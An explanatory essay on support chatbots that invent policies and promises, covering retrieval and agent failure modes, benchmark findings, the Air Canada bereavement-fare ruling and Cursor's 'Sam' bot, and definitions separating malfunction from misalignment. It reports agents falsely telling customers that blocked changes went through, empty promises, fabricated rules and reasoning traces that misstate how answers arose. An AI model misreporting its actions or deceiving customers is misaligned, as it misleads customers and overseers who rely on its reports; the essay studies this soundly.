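# Invented policies and promises by customer-service chatbots: malfunction or misalignment?

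## How support chatbots produce answers, and what their failures are called

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers customers' questions in a company's name, usually in a chat window or by email. Companies use them for common questions, such as where an order is, how to reset a password, or whether a ticket is refundable. Some of these programs have told customers about rules that did not exist. In the best-known cases, Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the terms of a discounted fare in 2022, and the support bot for the coding tool Cursor gave out a fictitious login rule in 2025. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article in the payments trade press, describes the failure in everyday language, saying that chatbots "fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy".

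Nearly everyone regards such cases as plain malfunctions. Whether that is right depends on how the chatbot produced the false sentence, which differs a lot between kinds of chatbot. An imaginary airline offers a discount on some tickets, but passengers must apply for it before flying. A customer who flew last week asks the airline's chatbot, "Can I claim the discount after my trip?", and the correct answer is no.

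### Scripted bots

The oldest design sends prewritten replies and generates no text. An employee lists the topics the bot should handle, with some typical phrasings and one reply for each. The software compares each customer message with those phrasings, using keywords or a small statistical classifier, and sends the reply for the closest topic. If no topic is close, it sends an apology and perhaps a link to a person.

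A scripted bot asked about the discount will probably print the correct reply, "You must apply before you travel". But the airline may have changed its rule without anyone updating the reply. Or the words "claim" and "after my trip" may match the question to the reply about lost luggage, so the customer reads that claims are open for 21 days after travel, a rule that applies only to luggage. In both cases an employee wrote the sentence, and anyone with access to the database can find it there word for word. A scripted bot cannot merge two rules, beyond printing one reply below another, or state a rule that nobody wrote.

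### Language models that write from company documents

A language model writes each reply from scratch, one word or part of a word at a time. Its training has two broad stages. First, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers to make it better at predicting what comes next. The model learns grammar, many facts, and what refund policies generally sound like. Then people or other programs score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts it further to make the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Neither stage reliably supplies a particular airline's current discount rule, because the training text contained, at best, an old copy of the airline's website.

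The deployer, meaning the company that puts the chatbot in front of customers (often not the one that built the model), steers it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation and that customers normally never see. The prompt can contain an entire rulebook. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests support agents in a simulated airline and a simulated shop, and the rules of each are "injected verbatim as the system prompt", according to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025). The prompt can also contain warnings. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) gives one simulated complaints agent a prompt that includes the line "Any promise you make will be treated as a company commitment." Such instructions are more text for the model to continue from, and they influence it only by making some replies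 more likely and others less likely.

Many companies have more rules than fit comfortably in a prompt, so designers add a search step and call the result retrieval-augmented generation. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of the kind that industry uses. It runs like this:

1. Software cuts the company's documents into passages.
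2. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a question comes in, it converts the question as well and fetches the passages whose numbers lie closest.
4. A second model puts these in order of relevance and discards the weaker ones.
5. The language model receives the question together with the surviving passages and writes the answer.

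Leung and colleagues sorted this pipeline's errors into 16 types by the stage that caused them. They left out faults in the documents themselves, which can also lead to a false answer to the discount question. Suppose the airline used to accept applications up to 90 days after travel, and the old help page is still in the collection. The search finds that page because it closely matches the question, and the model reproduces it accurately, so the customer gets a false answer even though every stage worked.

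The search can also fail to find the right passage. The customer wrote "discount", but the policy may call it a "reduced fare application". *ShopEase* (2026), a design for a support system, lists such mismatches as a problem in looking up policies. Splitting a document in the wrong place can also make the search miss a passage. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but the passage with the answer said only "the country", so the search ranked it as irrelevant. Without the right passage, the model may give a partial answer, decline to answer, or make up the missing information. For example, it might receive a page on who qualifies for the airline's discount that gives no deadline, and invent one.

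The model can also combine the right passages incorrectly. If the search returns the discount page along with a page on cancelled flights, which does allow requests after the travel date, the reply may apply the cancelled-flight deadline to the discount. No source supports the combined claim, even though each part comes from a real page. Leung and colleagues' system made a similar error when they asked what sentences two defendants had received. It gave one man's sentence correctly and then assigned the other a right to appeal it.

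These systems generally struggle when several rules apply at once. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 human-labelled cases from deployed chatbots. Nearly half (47.6%) involved more than one policy, and errors were about three times as common in those cases as in the rest. In a controlled comparison of five models, error rates ranged from 2.4% to 4.2% when a reply had to satisfy one requirement, and from 15.9% to 49.3% when it had to satisfy several. These figures are only a loose guide to how often chatbots misstate a rule, because the policies mostly govern what a chatbot may talk about, and wrongful refusals also count as errors.

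The remaining category is text with no source at all. When asked to summarise a patient's medical history, Leung and colleagues' system reported Parkinson's disease, although the records it had never mentioned the disease and described a generally healthy person. In a subtler case, the system was asked how much money a company had raised in December 2018. The documents did not say, but the system answered that the company had raised none. A deployer can instruct the model to admit when the documents contain no answer, and the consumer-complaints chatbot *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) was given this instruction. Its developers used a small model that is now old, and they found that retrieval greatly reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it.

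### Agents that can act

An agent is a language model with tools, which are operations that the surrounding software carries out when the model writes a request in the right format. The software adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues with another request or a message to the customer. The airline agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has tools to book, change and cancel reservations, send a certificate and transfer the customer to a human. Commercial products are adding agents too. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported their addition to Amazon's customer-service software on 30 November.

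With the discount question, a working agent looks up the reservation, sees that the flight has departed, checks the rule and declines. It can still fail in all the ways described earlier, and now a misread rule can lead to a payment. Whether the software blocks that payment depends on which rules the programmers put into the tools. In Yao and colleagues' simulated airline, the software rejects a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, but the baggage allowance is stated only in the written policy, and the agent enters the number itself. The refund tool in *trajectory-judge* (2026), another simulated support desk, checks that the order exists, that it has not already been refunded and that the amount does not exceed the total, but it does not check whether the customer is eligible.

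Customers can also introduce false claims. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents at a simulated bank with 698 internal documents. In about 4% of the failures, the agent took a customer's word for something it could have looked up, for instance that the bank had approved a dispute still under review. Unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searching accounted for about 23% of the failures, and rules that depend on one another for about 14.5%. The best agent completed only 25.5% of the tasks. When the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best result rose to 39.7%, so a large part of the difficulty plainly lay in applying the rules after finding them. The models tested date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones have surely improved on these scores.

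Agents also make false statements that contradict the logs of their own actions, which a model without tools has less occasion to do. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) ran 19 current models in a simulated company whose software blocked every change and, in most tasks, returned an error stating that nothing had changed. False claims about actions or records were still the most frequent violation, occurring in 290 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, and every model made at least one. Typically the model told a customer or colleague that the refused change had gone through. The researchers built a trap into each task, so the rate is weak evidence of how often agents make such claims in ordinary work.

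Conversely, an agent can reach the correct end state "while fabricating a policy detail", which is why *EVA-Bench*, a test of voice agents, scores truthfulness separately from task completion (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026). An agent might rightly refuse the discount but falsely tell the customer that the deadline had been 30 days before departure.

Many current models, with or without tools, write a reasoning trace before they answer. This text works towards the reply, and the deployer may hide it from the customer. Someone investigating a false answer could check the trace for signs of a guess, such as "the page gives no deadline, and most airlines allow 90 days". But the trace is also model output, shaped by training. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, a survey of how language models mislead people, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite research in which the stated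 reasoning did not match the processing behind the answer. They attribute the mismatch to training that rewarded plausible explanations over accurate ones.

### Invented policies and invented promises

An invented policy is a false claim about a rule, such as "Passengers can claim the discount up to 90 days after travel." An invented promise is a commitment that nobody authorised, such as "I'll credit the difference to your card by Friday." One can check a claimed policy against the company's documents. Checking a promise means finding out whether anybody with authority agreed to it and whether anything will carry it out. A chatbot can state a rule correctly and then promise an exception to it. Sadon and colleagues grade the two separately, with one class of violation for false claims about actions or records and another for promises that nothing in the records supports.

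Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a chatbot's promise empty if nothing in the chatbot's set-up could fulfil it. They distinguish three reasons: no tool performs the action ("I'll email you the summary"), the program will not be running at the time ("I'll remind you tomorrow"), or the action must be done by someone the program cannot instruct ("A colleague will call you back"). They count false reports of completed actions, such as "Done!", as a separate failure. Four small open models, with no tools and no information about their own set-up, failed in 45.9% of responses to 293 follow-up requests. Most of these failures were empty promises (37.2% of responses), and the rest were false reports. The automatic checker flagged too many responses, but after discounting its false alarms the researchers still put the rate at 31.5% or more. The failure rate was lower,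 at 12.0%, for requests from a customer-support collection. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far stronger model, failed in 4.4% of responses, though it also did the grading.

Adding a few sentences to the system prompt, saying that the model runs only when the user writes and cannot contact anyone, lowered the small models' failure rate to 25.0%. Missing information therefore caused a good part of the empty promises, as one would expect if they were gap-filling errors. The remaining failures are harder to explain that way, since the models had been given the facts.

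However, an empty promise is a different failure from an unauthorized one. An agent with a working refund tool can promise the airline's customer a refund and issue it within a minute, and that promise would pass Tang and colleagues' test even if the refund broke the company's rule.

### What to call the failure

A model's false statements are usually called hallucinations, but definitions of the term vary. *HalluDetect* (2025) gives a standard definition of hallucination as content that the input data or context does not support. The checklist in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) counts outdated information as well as fabricated rules. A chatbot that accurately repeats an expired help page has therefore hallucinated under the checklist but not under the definition. The narrower term confabulation avoids this ambiguity because it means a false statement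 that a system produces to fill a gap, in the same confident form as a true one. Repeating the expired page is not confabulation, since there was no gap to fill.

Confabulation describes how a sentence arose, while malfunction and misalignment classify the failure as a whole. In a malfunction, the system fails to do what it is meant to do, but not because it is pursuing an aim of its own. In misalignment, the system competently pursues something its developer or deployer did not want. Researchers use several competing definitions of misalignment and disagree mainly about whether the system must in some sense know what it is doing.

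The wording of a reply will not settle which of the two it is. Shi, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The same reasoning applies if the airline's chatbot wrongly tells a customer, "Yes, you can claim the discount within 90 days of your trip." The model may have had no information about the deadline and produced a plausible one. It may have had the correct page but agreed with what the customer seemed to hope because training had rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an objective, such as ending the chat with a satisfied customer, that the false answer served better than the truth. Only the last would be strategic deception in their sense. To establish it, they ask for evidence that the model had the objective, that it represented misleading the customer as a way to advance that objective,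 and that it selected the sentence on that basis.

Promises fit awkwardly into this scheme. Shi, Zhang and colleagues list false promises only under strategic deception, because they hold that a dishonest promise requires an intention not to keep it. But the small models in Tang and colleagues' experiment made hundreds of promises to send reminders with no sign of such an intention, and often stopped once the prompt described their situation. An invented promise looks more like a lie than an invented deadline does, but its cause can be equally mundane.

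The customer sees the same sentence in every case, and the company has the same duty to correct it. What would have to differ in the model, its training or its instructions for that sentence to count as misalignment?

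## What happened at Air Canada and at Cursor

The records of the two best-known cases are very different. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's written ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) contains part of the chatbot's reply, the dates, the prices and some of the later emails. The Cursor record consists of a customer's screenshot, a few posts by a co-founder, complaints on the company's forum, and press reports of a Reddit thread that moderators removed. Neither record explains how the software produced its false sentence, and people retelling the cases have often guessed.

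### The bereavement fare

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt, who needed to get from Vancouver to Toronto, asked the support chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. These are reduced fares for people who have to travel because a close relative has died or is about to. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer. The ruling reproduces two passages from it, with a gap between them, but not Moffatt's question.

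The first passage was accurate in stating that Air Canada offers such fares. According to the second, customers who had to leave at once or had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by filling in the airline's Ticket Refund Application form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page called "Bereavement travel", where the airline stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip was over.

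Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a representative said the bereavement fare was about C$380 for each flight. The tribunal had no evidence that the representative said anything about applying after travel. Moffatt then bought a ticket to Toronto for the next day for C$794.98. On 16 November, Moffatt bought a ticket home for the 18th for C$845.38. Moffatt first applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, six days after buying the first ticket.

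Months of emails followed. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot and confirmed that they had completed the form and provided a death certificate. Three days later a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the other page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not pay the refund. It later told the tribunal that it had provided a C$200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt said they had not accepted it.

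Air Canada's actual rule is less well documented than the one its chatbot invented. The airline supplied a screenshot of part of a page, and the tribunal inferred that this was the page behind the link. The wording excluded requests made after the end of travel, but on 17 November Moffatt's flight home was still a day away, so the trip was arguably not over. The ruling does not address this. *Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline’s chatbot*, a forum post that reproduces part of a news report, gives a stricter rule, under which the airline refuses refunds once the customer has booked. Under both versions of the rule, the chatbot was wrong to offer the reduced rate to people who had already travelled.

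### The ruling

The Civil Resolution Tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on written evidence, without an oral hearing, and published his reasons on 14 February 2024. Moffatt had to show only that each part of the claim was more likely true than not.

Moffatt had not put a legal name to the complaint. Rivers treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, which can arise when a seller does not take reasonable care to make sure that what it tells customers is accurate. To succeed, a claimant has to establish five things:

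1. **Duty of care.** Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was selling a service and Moffatt was its customer.
2. **An untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement.** This needed little argument. Air Canada's own defence was that customers could not claim the fare retroactively, so it was in no position to maintain that the chatbot had been right.
3. **Negligence.** Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada replied that the correct information was elsewhere on the site. He answered that it had not explained why the other page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.
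4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had relied on the reply, and had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
5. **Damage.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. Moffatt's conduct supported this, since they had looked into the bereavement options before buying and pursued the refund persistently afterwards.

The negligence finding is the most relevant to how the chatbot worked, but it rests on very little technical evidence. Rivers discussed no testing records, design documents or history of complaints. He inferred a lack of care from the false reply and the airline's weak explanations. That inference may be adequate for a small claim, but it does not establish what went wrong inside the software.

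Air Canada also based a defence on its tariff, which is its contract with passengers. It described what the tariff said but did not file the relevant pages, and Rivers held that a company of its experience should have known to file them.

The best-known part of the ruling concerns another of Air Canada's defences, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers noted that the airline gave no reason for this. He then wrote that "in effect" it was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and he called this a remarkable submission. This was his interpretation of the argument, but retellings tend to drop the "in effect". Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025), for example, presents the phrase as a quotation from the airline.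 Nothing in the ruling indicates that Air Canada described its chatbot as an independent being. In Rivers's summary, the airline denied responsibility for its human staff as well as the chatbot.

Rivers answered that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site, whether it appears on a fixed page or comes from a chatbot. By this reasoning, the outcome would have been the same whether an employee had mistyped a web page, a stored reply had gone out of date, or a language model had made up a rule. Rivers could decide the case without discussing artificial intelligence, so the most cited ruling on chatbot errors contains almost nothing about it.

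Rivers awarded damages for careless misinformation, measured so that Moffatt received roughly what the chatbot had offered. Strictly, he did not make the false rule binding, but headlines have also been imprecise about this. Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, a note by an American law firm, says in its subtitle that the airline had to honour a policy its chatbot had fabricated.

### The award

Rivers calculated damages to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation. He measured them as the difference between the price paid and the market value at the time, and used the C$380 from the telephone call as the market value. The airline was best placed to know its own fares and had offered no other figure, so he assumed that any evidence it held would not have helped it.

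Moffatt had treated C$380 as the full price of each flight, so he claimed everything he had paid above C$760. But Rivers held that reduced-fare tickets would have included fixed charges and sales tax on top of the fare, as the original tickets had. He added the same fixed charges to C$380, applied the tax for each leg (5% on the way out and 13% on the way back, judging by his figures), and compared the results with what Moffatt had paid.

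The method is clear, but the ruling contains two addition errors. The table below applies Rivers's method to his own inputs, in Canadian dollars, and shows where his totals differ.

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Both flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | 794.98 | 845.38 | 1,640.36 (ruling: 1,630.36) |
| Bereavement fare | 380.00 | 380.00 | 760.00 |
| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 67.12 | 129.24 |
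| Sales tax | 22.11 | 58.13 | 80.24 |
| Price Moffatt should have paid | 464.23 (ruling: 474.23) | 505.25 | 969.48 (ruling: 979.48) |
| Difference | 330.75 | 340.13 | 670.88 (ruling: 650.88) |

The tribunal understated the total paid by C$10 and overstated the recalculated price of the first ticket by C$10, so its award of C$650.88 is C$20 less than its own method gives. Rivers also wrongly corrected Moffatt's arithmetic. Moffatt had subtracted C$760 from the true total to get C$880.36, but Rivers used the wrong total and said the actual difference was C$870.36.

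He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 within 14 days: the C$650.88, C$36.14 in interest from 17 November 2022, and C$125 in tribunal fees.

The ruling itself contains two false figures, stated as confidently as the correct ones. Both errors favour the airline, but nobody would suspect a motive from only two. People also assume that chatbots' errors have no motive behind them, and both assumptions rest on background knowledge about how such mistakes usually arise.

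### What kind of chatbot it was

Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers used a general description: an automated system that provides information in response to a person's prompts. That description fits both a scripted bot and a language model, so the ruling does not establish which one Moffatt was using.

Later accounts often assume that Air Canada's chatbot used a language model. The Mary Sue, a popular-culture site, attributed the case to generative AI's tendency to hallucinate. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune article about Cursor, reported that a security company's chief executive listed Air Canada's "AI chatbot" among earlier hallucinations. He also said it had misinformed "customers", although the ruling documents only one. The evidence before the tribunal does not establish any of these claims.

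The date, however, makes it less likely that Air Canada's chatbot used a language model. Moffatt's exchange took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Companies could already rent access to language models, so the date does not rule one out. But few let them write unscripted answers to the public, and most support bots of the period sent stored replies.

Some weak clues also suggest that an employee wrote the reply. It names a specific form, counts the 90 days from the date the ticket was issued rather than from the flight, and includes formatting and a working link to the relevant page. When the airline admitted the error, it spoke of updating the chatbot, which sounds like editing a stored answer. But language models readily produce forms, deadlines and links, and a company would also speak of "updating" a chatbot if it meant changing the documents that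 a model draws on.

If Air Canada's chatbot was scripted, matching the question to the wrong topic cannot be the whole explanation, because the false passage itself mentions the bereavement rate. An employee may have misunderstood the policy when writing the reply. Or the 90-day rule may once have been real, and the airline may have changed it without updating the chatbot. An abandoned rule would explain why the reply included a form and a starting date, since a real procedure needs both. The ruling does not settle this either. It contains no earlier version of the bereavement policy, and Air Canada failed to file the tariff, which might have helped.

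Saying that the chatbot confabulated assumes that a language model wrote the reply and that no text it was given contained the 90-day rule. The ruling supports neither assumption, so "confabulated" is an inference, and judging by the date alone, a stored reply seems more likely. If an employee wrote the sentence, the chatbot only looked it up and printed it. It did not fill a gap or pursue a goal, so the question of misalignment would not arise, and the most famous example of a chatbot inventing a policy would involve no invention by a chatbot.

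### An email from "Sam"

There is no such doubt about what produced the false statement at Cursor, because the company attributed it to an AI system. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, made by the startup Anysphere. It launched in 2023 and reached $100 million in annual revenue by spring 2025, according to Goldman. Many of its customers are professional programmers who work on several computers in a day.

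In April 2025 some Cursor users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. On 14 April a developer who posts on Reddit as BrokenToasterOven had this problem while switching between a desktop, a laptop and a remote machine, and wrote to Cursor's support address. Creative Collaboration's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), a repost of a report by the technology site Ars Technica, gives the fullest account of what came next. A reply signed "Sam" soon arrived, saying that Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature" and that the logouts were therefore expected. The developer did not suspect that Sam was a program.

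The developer described the problem on the Reddit forum for Cursor users, and readers took the email as official confirmation that the company had changed its policy. Several said they were cancelling. The developer had already cancelled and said their workplace was "purging it completely". Moderators then locked the thread and removed the post, but the email survives in a screenshot and in press quotations.

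Nobody has published a count of the cancellations. Creative Collaboration describes complaints, threats to cancel and several public announcements, while Goldman writes of a wave of cancellations. The number of customers who received the false answer is also uncertain. Most accounts follow the one developer, but The Register, a technology news site whose report appears in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, wrote that "some folks" who asked about the logouts received such a reply. The number matters for diagnosis because a language model picks its words partly at random and can produce an isolated error by chance. If several customers independently got the same false rule, the cause was probably more stable, such as a misleading document, an instruction, or a question that the model reliably answered in the same wrong way.

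### The company's explanation

According to Fanatical Futurist, the company first responded about three hours after the complaint. The response appeared on Reddit, and both Goldman and The Register attribute it to Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders. "We have no such policy," he wrote, adding that customers were free to use Cursor on multiple machines. He called the email "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating whether a recent change to improve the security of sessions had caused the problem. A session is the record a service uses to recognise a device as logged in, so the user does not have to enter a password each time.

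Truell gave more detail on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. According to Slashdot, he said the company used AI-assisted responses as a first filter for support emails and had now begun to label them clearly. It had refunded the developer who raised the issue. The logouts seemed to come from a race condition that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, and the company had fixed it.

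A race condition is a bug in which the result depends on the order in which operations happen to finish. The published explanation does not describe the mechanics, but a typical case might begin with the editor sending the server a login request. On a fast connection, the response would arrive before the editor resent the request, but on a slow one the editor would time out and resend it, perhaps several times. The server would eventually grant every request and open a session for each.

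One user had reported on Cursor's forum, in *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, that a single login on a Windows computer had created more than ten active sessions and logged out a second device. Others reported the same problem, and some traced it to version 0.48.9 of the editor and found that it disappeared when they went back to 0.48.7. In a longer thread, *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a participant reported that two Cursor windows open on the same computer could also log each other out. This is hard to reconcile with Sam's explanation, since a one-device limit should not affect two windows on the same computer, but it fits a fault in how sessions were created very well.

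A device limit may explain why extra sessions would push out old ones. In the forum post *Lower the limit to 2 devices per account*, a user mentions that Cursor allowed ten devices per account. If the software counted sessions against a limit of that size, ten unwanted sessions would fill it and displace any earlier ones. This is a guess, as the post is undated and comes from a customer. But an error message that another customer quotes in *Too many computers used within the last 24 hours* confirms that Cursor enforced some limit on computers per account, at least at one time.

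### Why the invented rule was plausible

A one-device rule would have had roughly the effect that customers saw, since logging in on a second machine logged them out of the first. Software companies do restrict subscriptions this way, partly to stop people from sharing accounts, and they often present the restriction as a security measure. A language model with no information about the bug would still have been trained on many explanations of this kind.

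The recent change to session security made the rule even more plausible. eWeek, a trade publication, attributed the logouts to a security update. If the documents that the bot could search included a note about that change, the model could easily have produced the phrase "core security feature" by presenting the change's unintended effect as a deliberate policy. Anysphere has not said whether the bot had any information about the change, so this explanation is only a possibility.

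Some customers on the forum reached a similar conclusion. Earlier in the thread *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, people asked what was "with this rule" and objected that the company had not mentioned such restrictions at the time of purchase. One participant later defended the supposed policy as a sensible measure against account sharing. None of them mentioned an email from Sam. If people with no inside knowledge had independently invented the same rule from the same symptoms, that would be good evidence for the gap-filling explanation.

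But they may not have been independent, because early in the thread an unnamed participant told the others not to use Cursor on multiple devices simultaneously, and many of the complaints about a "rule" came after that. A later reply in the same thread appears to come from the company. Its author writes as "we", apologises in effect for "some changes we made", and promises a fix within 24 hours, but also says that "it is true you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time". The preserved copy of the thread gives no name or date for this reply, so only the wording suggests that it came from the company.

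If an employee did write the forum reply, then Truell's "no such policy" needs some qualification. Perhaps Cursor informally expected customers not to use two machines at once, and Truell either didn't count this as a policy or didn't know about it. The employee may also have been mistaken, or may have put a vague idea too strongly. Sam's statement was false in any of these cases. The reply also says that the company wants to support people who own several machines and switch between them, which is what BrokenToasterOven was doing and what Sam's rule would have forbidden.

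How far the bot's answer was from the truth does depend on what the actual policy was, though. A model that turned a ten-device limit into a one-device limit was making things up, but a model could have turned "one machine at a time" into "one device per subscription" by paraphrasing a support document badly. Under Leung and colleagues' classification, the first error would be an answer without a source and the second a misreading of one. Without dates, it is also impossible to tell whether the bot could have drawn on the forum reply, or whether the person who wrote the reply had got the idea from the bot.

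Cursor may also have published little guidance on device limits. The customer who reported the error message about too many computers had searched Cursor's website for a limit and found nothing clear. If the support bot searched the same public pages, it would also have found no answer there.

### What Anysphere did not disclose

Truell's posts show that an AI system wrote the email and that the company rejected its content. They do not identify the model, any documents it could search or the instructions in its system prompt, and they include no reasoning trace or log of the exchange. Goldman reports that Cursor did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

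Cursor has not published any support documents, system prompt or model trace from the incident, and each could change the diagnosis. If a support document contained the one-device rule, the email accurately copied a bad source. If the system prompt told the bot to present logouts as intended behaviour, responsibility would shift to whoever wrote the prompt. It would be alarming if a trace showed that the model identified a bug and then chose to hide it. There is no sign of any of the three, but that is weak evidence while the material remains unpublished.

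The phrase "AI-assisted responses" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the bot wrote and sent the emails alone, or that a person could look at a draft before it went out. Truell called the bot "front-line" and described the AI responses as a first filter, which suggests that no one read Sam's email before the customer did, but he did not say so outright.

In a post that Goldman quotes, Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised Anysphere for failing to tell users that Sam was a bot, and wrote that users hate "being tricked by a machine posing as a human". This criticism is separate from the one about the false rule. A company normally chooses the signature when it sets up its support system, so if the name "Sam" misled customers, Anysphere was presumably responsible. The company dealt with this problem by labelling the emails, which warns customers that an answer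 may be wrong but doesn't make the answers more accurate.

### What the two cases share

Press coverage of both cases mixes the language of misalignment with that of malfunction. Goldman's headline describes the support bot as going "rogue", and Manatt uses the same word for automated systems like the airline's. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, writes of a chatbot "deciding to create a new company policy". Taken literally, these phrases describe misalignment, but the explanation that usually accompanies them is hallucination, which is a malfunction. The facts on record support that explanation much more than they support misalignment.

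In each case the record centres on one false claim about a rule. Neither bot is known to have promised to do anything itself, taken any action on the customer's account, or defended the claim when challenged. Air Canada's chatbot supplied a link that contradicted its claim, which would be strange for a deceiver but natural for a stored reply that somebody had forgotten to revise. No one visibly benefited from either error. The airline's chatbot offered a refund the airline did not want to give, and Cursor's support bot gave paying customers a reason to leave.

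The companies' reactions show that neither wanted its bot to make the statement. Misalignment would also require the bot to have been pursuing a goal, and nothing known about either case suggests that it was. But Rivers had no legal reason to look for a goal, and all that Anysphere published about the bot from its investigation was that its answer had been incorrect.

The two companies treated their customers very differently. Anysphere said within hours that the rule was false, fixed the bug and refunded the developer, although Goldman thought even this came too late. Air Canada did not admit until February 2023 that its chatbot's words were misleading. It then contested Moffatt's claim before the tribunal, and a year later it was still arguing that it could not be held liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

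## The view that the chatbot malfunctioned

The majority view is that the chatbot malfunctioned. Its deployer set it up to state the company's rules, it stated a rule the company did not have, and nothing on record suggests that it was trying to do anything else. The 90-day claim window and the one-device limit could each have come from an ordinary cause, such as an expired page, a missed passage, two rules combined by mistake, or a plausible guess where information was missing. A hidden aim would not explain anything that these causes leave unexplained.

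The view does not depend on which of these causes was at work, so it is unaffected by the doubt about whether Air Canada's chatbot used a language model. Language models also fill gaps with invented details even when there is nothing to gain. Leung and colleagues' pipeline made up a case of Parkinson's disease, and it is hard to think of an aim behind that.

If the chatbot malfunctioned, the remedies are routine: correcting the documents, improving the search, testing the bot on common questions, and checking its replies against the written policy before they go out. A bot with an aim of its own would need different treatment, because better documents would not change that aim.

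Both companies disowned the rules their bots had stated, so no one disputes that the bots failed at their job. It is harder to settle whether an aim lay behind the failure, partly because researchers disagree about how to distinguish error from misalignment.

### Trying, being able and knowing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the best-known definition of alignment in 2018 and restated it in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), where he called the property intent alignment. A system is aligned in this sense if it is "trying to do what we want it to do", and misaligned if it is not.

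An aligned system in this sense can still make mistakes. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for someone, believing that this person likes them, but the person prefers oranges. The assistant was still trying to do what the person wanted. Knowing more about the person's tastes would make the assistant better at the job, but no more aligned. By the same reasoning, a support bot that tries to state the refund rule and gets it wrong is aligned, though bad at its job.

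*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its code-writing model Codex, replaces trying with something easier to test. Informally, a system is misaligned if it is "capable" of a task we want done but "chooses" not to do it. If it lacks the ability, "it is just incompetent". The scare quotes around "chooses" are in the original, and the more precise version in the appendix does without choice altogether. There, a model is misaligned if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, and two conditions hold:

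1. The model could have produced the preferred output.
2. It can tell situations where the user wants that output from situations where the user wants the other one.

Ability includes latent ability, which researchers could bring out by rewording the prompt or training the model a little more. The conditions are sufficient for misalignment but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned.

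To test this, the researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, some preceded by three solved examples. The examples were either correct or contained a subtle bug, such as counting one step too far. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code regardless of the examples helped only a little. Because the correct examples had shown that Codex could do better, the researchers concluded that it was misaligned, without supposing that it was hostile to the user. In their view, a model trained to predict text is better described as trying to continue the prompt with similar text than as trying to help.

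The precise test therefore supports the majority view much less than the phrase "just incompetent" suggests. Under this test, a text predictor that continues buggy code with more buggy code is misaligned, although most people would say it has malfunctioned.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. A misaligned system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". A system that makes a mistake also causes harm the developer never wanted, but it is unaware that its output will have that effect. For example, an agent makes a mistake if it burns out a power line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. A system is misaligned if it gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny but that it knows are wrong. Under these definitions,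 a chatbot that gives a customer a false refund rule is making a mistake if it confabulated the rule and is misaligned if it lied.

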